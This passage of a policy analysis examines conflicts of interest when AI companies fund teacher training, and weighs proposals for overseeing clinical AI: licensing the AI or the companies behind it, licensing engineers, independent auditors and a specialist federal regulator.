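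Evidence from medicine suggests that such councils could favor companies with financial ties to their members. In 2014 the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a study of nearly 1,400 experts who had voted on drugs for the FDA's advisory committees. Experts with no financial ties voted in favor of the drug's maker about 52% of the time. The figure was 63% for experts with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory boards and had no ties to its competitors. Experts with ties to several competing companies showed no clear bias. The money may not have changed anyone's vote, since companies may prefer to recruit experts who already like their drugs. Either way, a regulator who wants neutral advice has reason to avoid experts tied only to the drug's maker.

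### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) opened the National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three AI companies. It aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about one in ten US teachers. The academy has also written a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, which it asks the same companies to sign.

| Company | Contribution to the academy | Has it signed the standard? |
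|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $12.5 million over five years | Yes, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | $8 million over five years, plus $2 million in technical help | Still negotiating in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | $500,000 for the first year | Yes, November 2026 |

The union set conditions for the money. Educators design and lead the courses, which include several companies' tools, and the union owns the material (Gecker, 2025, *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*). The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, set similar terms for a $325,000 grant from Microsoft.

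So far, the money doesn't seem to have bought the union's support. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a tax on big technology companies and limits on AI for pupils. The union also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, according to *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). Weingarten said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, though she negotiated the deal and has a reason to defend it.

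The funders may also have a subtler influence on whether teachers use AI at all, which is harder to rule out. At a workshop in San Antonio that Gecker attended, teachers made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and the trainer told them that AI was part of their world whether they liked it or not. Using several companies' tools stops the courses from favouring one product, but the courses could still favour using AI in class, which would benefit all three funders.

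The standard is a better test of the union's independence, because the academy is judging its own funders. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) describes a ban on companion chatbots and on using pupils' data to train AI models, except for certain safety purposes. AFT (2026) calls the Anthropic agreement legally binding too. Weingarten said in May that the companies were slow to sign because they would have to change their products, which suggests that the terms required concessions from them.

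The text also has gaps that suit the companies. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) covers only products designed and marketed mainly for education, so it leaves out a general-purpose assistant that a school licenses. A company may use de-identified technical data to improve its products, though not to train generative models. If a company breaks the terms, the academy can't expel it just because it hasn't finished fixing the breach, as long as it is working diligently to do so. The company must pay for the legal defence of the academy and the union if a school or user sues them over its product.

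Such clauses are common in commercial contracts, so they don't prove that the $12.5 million weakened the standard. It would be stronger evidence if the academy set stricter terms for a company that gave it nothing. One unusually strong clause requires each company to fund a study of how AI in schools performs for different groups of pupils, and bars the company from choosing the researchers or delaying or editing what they publish.

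Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, welcomed the privacy rules, but its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) warns that the deal could lead schools to think generative AI is safe and effective for children. Most of the standard's requirements concern privacy, security and the control of data, and a company can meet those requirements with an AI tutor that teaches fractions badly. But the standard's text describes it as "a seal of excellence", which a head teacher may well take to mean that the product teaches well.

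### Which remedies work

Adding members of the public to licensing boards is a common proposal for stopping professions from protecting themselves. The economists Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared American medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that public oversight made no apparent difference to how often boards disciplined doctors. Larger boards, boards with more staff and boards independent of the rest of state government disciplined doctors more often. Lay members usually have no experience of medicine or regulation, so they may defer to the doctors on the board. They might do better on questions of competition, because asking why patients shouldn't have a cheaper option requires no medical training.

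State supervision, which the Supreme Court required in the dental case, lets someone outside the profession overrule a decision that protects the profession. But the supervisor may have its own bias. In Utah, an office whose aims include promoting innovation helped reject the medical board's request. Publishing reasons helps, because outsiders could read the board's letter and the state's reply and see which points each left unanswered. It takes little effort, though people can write respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

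Medicine's most widely tried remedy is disclosure. Since 2013, American makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report their payments to doctors, and anyone can look them up. A 2016 study used these records to examine about 280,000 doctors and found that those who had accepted even one company meal, typically worth less than $20, prescribed more of the drug being promoted. The study can't show that the meals caused this, since salespeople may feed doctors who already like the drug. But without the records, nobody could have studied the pattern on that scale. The law usually wouldn't cover a chatbot company's payments to psychologists for advice, but legislators could extend it.

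But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In experiments published in 2005, researchers paid advisers to push other people's estimates up. The advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the payment, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Limits on gifts seem to do more. A 2017 study of doctors' actual prescribing found a modest change after 19 American teaching hospitals restricted visits and gifts from drug salespeople. Promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points, from about 19%.

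The equivalent for the teachers' academy would be to replace the companies' money. Weingarten told Gecker that nobody else was offering to help. But $23 million over five years is $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each of the union's 1.8 million members. The union could pay that from its dues, and teachers might trust the academy more if it did.

Random assignment would stop companies from choosing lenient reviewers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things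 at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

A state could copy the whole arrangement for AI prescribing. It would charge each company a fee, pay doctors a fixed rate from the common fund and assign cases to them at random. A second doctor would recheck some approvals. A company could then no longer give more work to doctors who approve everything, and the state could use the rechecks to identify those doctors.

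## Would it be better to license the AI or create new overseers?

Even if a state assigned and paid its reviewers fairly, a licensing board could discipline only the reviewers, not the AI they check. Some researchers would therefore license the AI as well. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes that American regulators license clinical AI much as they license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

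They argue that the FDA's rules for medical devices don't suit generative AI. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but one general-purpose model can interpret lab results, suggest a dose and answer patients' questions. Penn LDI adds that one company may build the model, another may adapt it and others may supply plug-ins, so nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

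### How an AI would earn a licence

A chatbot that advises patients on medication would first take national board examinations written for AI. It would then work under supervision in an accredited hospital, as a new doctor does during residency. If it did well, it would receive a licence listing what it may do, for which patients and with how much supervision. For example, it might be allowed to explain side effects on its own but need a pharmacist's approval before telling anyone to stop a drug.

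Each hospital's AI committee would decide which licensed functions to allow, and could switch the chatbot off if its results were poor. Every year the chatbot would take updated tests, and a board would review reports on its clinical performance. "Digital boards" would also receive complaints. They could put the chatbot on probation, order a fix, or suspend or revoke its licence, and a public database would list the models they had disciplined.

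Ideally, a new federal board would oversee all this. The FDA could still assess models before release, so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent. This would give medical boards power over the chatbot itself, which they mostly lack today. But the boards would share one product, so if one state's board ordered a change that another's opposed, the developer would have to run two versions or let one state decide for both.

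The proposal would make the supervising clinician and her institution liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer liable where the AI works with more autonomy.

### Objections and revisions

In the accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. But they expect that a central regulator would still have to examine each model's particular dangers before release. They also think the proposal doesn't settle who would be responsible for the AI's errors, and they doubt that experience with people would give medical boards enough expertise in AI.

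A second group, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, developed the idea in April 2026. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the federal health department. Bergman described to Penn LDI how the office might license an AI for a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. Its licence would cover only that setting and expire after a year or two.

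Bressman now accepts either a new office or a centralised system within the FDA, and warns that states experimenting with licensing should not let developers set the terms.

The exam is probably the least useful part of these plans. A medical AI has already scored 100% on questions in the style of the licensing exam, so the exam would reject few strong models. The supervised period would show more about how the AI performs in practice, because it would have to deal with real patients, some of whom forget to mention other drugs they take.

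### Copies, updates and punishment

A medical licence works partly because the doctor who passed the exam is the same person who treats the patients, and she changes slowly. An AI model can run as thousands of copies, its developer can change them all overnight, and other companies can build it into products with their own instructions and data.

This makes it hard to say what the licence covers. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that under the original proposal the developer would get a licence for the base model. Bergman argues that the risk depends on where and how people use a model, which seems right. The same model might give good advice about ibuprofen with access to a patient's drug list and bad advice without it. But if every product and setting needs its own licence, regulators will have far more licences to grant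 and renew.

Copying also makes a short trial less reassuring. Suppose an AI harms none of its first 1,000 supervised patients. By the rule of three, it could still harm up to about three in every 1,000. A new doctor with the same record who sees 2,000 patients a year might harm six of them, while an AI that treats a million a year might harm 3,000.

In other ways a model is easier to regulate than a doctor. It can answer 50,000 test questions and repeat them after each update. If its developer fixes the advice on ibuprofen, every copy can have the correction the same day. A yearly retest wastes the ability to test this often and is too slow for a product like ChatGPT, whose models change every few months.

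Punishment is harder to transfer to AI, because a model has no career to protect. Suspending a model would still prevent further harm, though a board might hesitate to do it. Colleagues can cover for one suspended doctor, but if 300 hospitals depend on a model, its suspension could disrupt care in all of them at once.

### Binding the company

The natural reply is that the licence can bind the company, which does care about losing its income. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* summarises one such argument for professional regulators, under which organisations that develop or deploy AI for professional work would have to test its accuracy, keep records, arrange human oversight and pay for foreseeable harm. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, uses the word "licensure" in an October 2026 framework. But Nonalgorithmic's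 *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) notes that a footnote in the framework limits the word to permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity".

A company's licence would be more like a hospital's than a doctor's. States already license hospitals and pharmacies, so this is not a serious flaw. But if a board asked why a model gave a particular answer, as it can ask a doctor why she made a decision, the company might be unable to explain.

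The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale started, has written a model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It would license companies to provide care through AI, in some cases with no human reviewing individual decisions. A company would start with a two-year provisional licence and get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as human clinicians.

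The best argument for the bill is that people will use medical AI anyway, and the state can protect them better if it brings the AI into the health system. Licensed companies would have to carry malpractice insurance, report how their AI performs, and keep a record of each software version for two years so that an investigator could rerun a disputed decision. They couldn't show patients advertisements during a consultation.

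Several other terms favour the companies:

- If the state misses its deadline, usually 90 days, the company gets a temporary licence by swearing that it meets the requirements.
- The version records needn't include another company's model if the licensee has no access to its workings. The bill's own example is a general-purpose language model, which may be the very part that produced the bad advice.
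- A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, so four members can block it. Four seats are for experts in fields such as health technology and AI, and four are for licensed clinicians.

The two-thirds rule mainly protects companies, because rules that loosen restrictions are exempt from it. The institute defends it as protection against professional turf wars, a reasonable worry after the dentists' campaign in North Carolina. The bill would also bar other licensing boards from restricting reliance on a licensed service, so a medical board couldn't tell doctors to stop using one it thought dangerous. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, an earlier version of the bill, required only one of the AI board's 11 members to be a physician.

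Utah may bind companies through liability instead. In November its AI office posted draft legislation, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes. Under the draft, if a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, a patient could sue anyone who controls the system, including the developer, for malpractice as they could a health care provider. The patient could collect the full award from any one of them.

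The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches her, with the ability to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time. By this definition, only the first phase of Doctronic's pilot could qualify. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in that phase in early November. Systems without meaningful review could operate only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's.

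### Where the bills stand

Neither Congress nor any state seems to have passed a law that licenses AI as a health care provider. A bill in Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, notes that the bill doesn't cover what happens if the AI is wrong or how humans would stay involved. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and Modern Action lists its referral to a House committee that month as the latest action. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* (2026) lists no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

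According to Nonalgorithmic, a newer federal proposal would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. The proposal is a discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy, and comments on it closed on 1 December.

Legislators introduced versions of the Cicero bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) shows that the Iowa bill got no further than the House Appropriations Committee, which last took it up on 1 April. The bill could return in 2027. The Cicero Institute published a revised version in September, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, offers a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

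### Licensed engineers and independent auditors

Legislators could instead license the people who build AI. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, would require AI engineers to study at accredited universities, hold a licence and follow a code of conduct. A professional board could suspend those who broke the code, and the people they harmed could sue them for malpractice. Sharma's best argument is that engineers make choices about training data and testing before any patient sees the product, and an engineer whose licence is at risk has a reason to refuse an unsafe deadline. She also thinks that licensing companies or products would strengthen the largest firms, whereas licensed engineers could leave and start their own companies.

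Engineers can see more of the system than any outsider. But their employer pays them, and Sharma expects it to pay for their malpractice insurance too, which would weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Hundreds of people may contribute to one model, so a board would struggle to decide whose licence to suspend. Courts would judge engineers by their profession's own customs, which would let a careless industry set a low standard. Engineers may also know nothing about the subject the system advises on, such as the drug warfarin.

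*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by auditors who don't work for the developer. They interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its AI affects, and examine the data and test results. The researchers tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found problems specific to each system, but two trials by the review's own designers are only early evidence that it works.

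Kim and colleagues acknowledge that outside auditors may not get the data they need, and that their training and accreditation are at an early stage. They also report that audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable. An auditor may have no power to make a company act on a damning report, but legislators could have the report sent to an authority that does. Steptoe (2026) lists two California bills that, as introduced, would require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, with the auditor's report going to the attorney general. The state would also have to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, as Gujarat did with its factories.

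### A specialist regulator

Bergman's proposed office would be a specialist public regulator. It could refuse to certify an AI, and its decisions would bind the states. Unlike a medical board, it could employ engineers, statisticians and clinicians full time, and it would need to examine each system only once for the whole country.

The office's independence is less certain. Developers' fees would pay for it, as drug companies' fees pay for part of the FDA's work, and a regulator that depends on fees may feel pressure to approve products quickly. A president who wanted faster approvals could also appoint a sympathetic director. Congress would first have to create the office.

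| Overseer | Authority | Access to information | Competence | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital licensing boards (Bressman and colleagues) | Could suspend a model or order a fix | Yearly tests, clinical results and complaints | Strong in medicine, doubtful in AI | Depends on who appoints and funds them | Poor if each state works alone |
| State licensing of companies (Cicero Institute) | Could revoke a licence, but would struggle to tighten the rules | Version records, except for some outside models | Mixed, but the expert board mostly advises | The governor could remove board members at any time | Fees would help, but the deadline is tight |
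| Licensed AI engineers | Could refuse to approve unsafe work | The best of the five | Strong in software, weak in medicine | Weak, since the developer employs them | Good, since they already work on the system |
| Independent auditors | None unless a law provides it | Often only what the company shares | Varies, with little accreditation | Good if the company doesn't choose them | Limited by the number of trained auditors |
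| Specialist regulator | Strong if Congress grants it | Strong if it can demand records | Could hire every kind of expert it needs | At risk from fees and politics | Depends on its budget |

*These are judgements about the proposals as written, because most of them exist only on paper.*

The specialist regulator looks best on authority and competence, and it could use most of the steps Bressman and colleagues suggest without treating the AI as a clinician. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, gives a good reason not to treat it as one. He points out that an AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician (Nonalgorithmic, *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026).

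### What professionals would still do

All five overseers would need clinicians to set standards, such as whether "ask your pharmacist" is a safe answer to the question about ibuprofen or an evasion that should fail the test. The Cicero bill's benchmark, the performance of a reasonably prudent human provider, is of little use until clinicians say what such a provider would do. Bergman proposes that specialty boards and the body that accredits doctors' training help set the standards. Licensed engineers would need the most help, because their training wouldn't cover these questions.

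Clinicians would also have to judge borderline cases. The FDA has noted that a chatbot may begin by informing a patient and end by directing her, and a regulator or auditor would need someone with clinical experience to say when that happened. Sharfstein's example is a counselling agent that may help in moderation but harm someone who uses it for more than 12 hours a day. Nonalgorithmic argues that a clinician can tell helpful use from harmful use and software can't. That is only partly true, because software can count hours. A clinician is more useful when a lonely man talks to the agent for two hours a day and it's unclear whether he is getting better.

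Investigating harm takes both kinds of expertise. If a patient on warfarin bleeds after taking ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice, an engineer can find out which version of the chatbot she used and whether it had her drug list. A doctor has to judge whether the ibuprofen caused the bleeding, since some people on warfarin bleed without it. Under the Cicero bill, the head of the state's licensing division would run the investigation and would have to bring in such a doctor.

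The proposals differ most over whether professionals should approve individual decisions. Bressman and colleagues would keep a supervising clinician for higher-risk functions, while the Cicero bill would let fully autonomous services work without one. Licensing engineers or hiring auditors would leave the question to other laws. The rural AI that Bergman describes might take a patient's history and recommend treatment but need a clinician to prescribe. But Bergman argues that AI can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors only if it handles some care with little or no supervision. Clinicians would then approve decisions mainly during the trial period and in the cases the AI passes to them.
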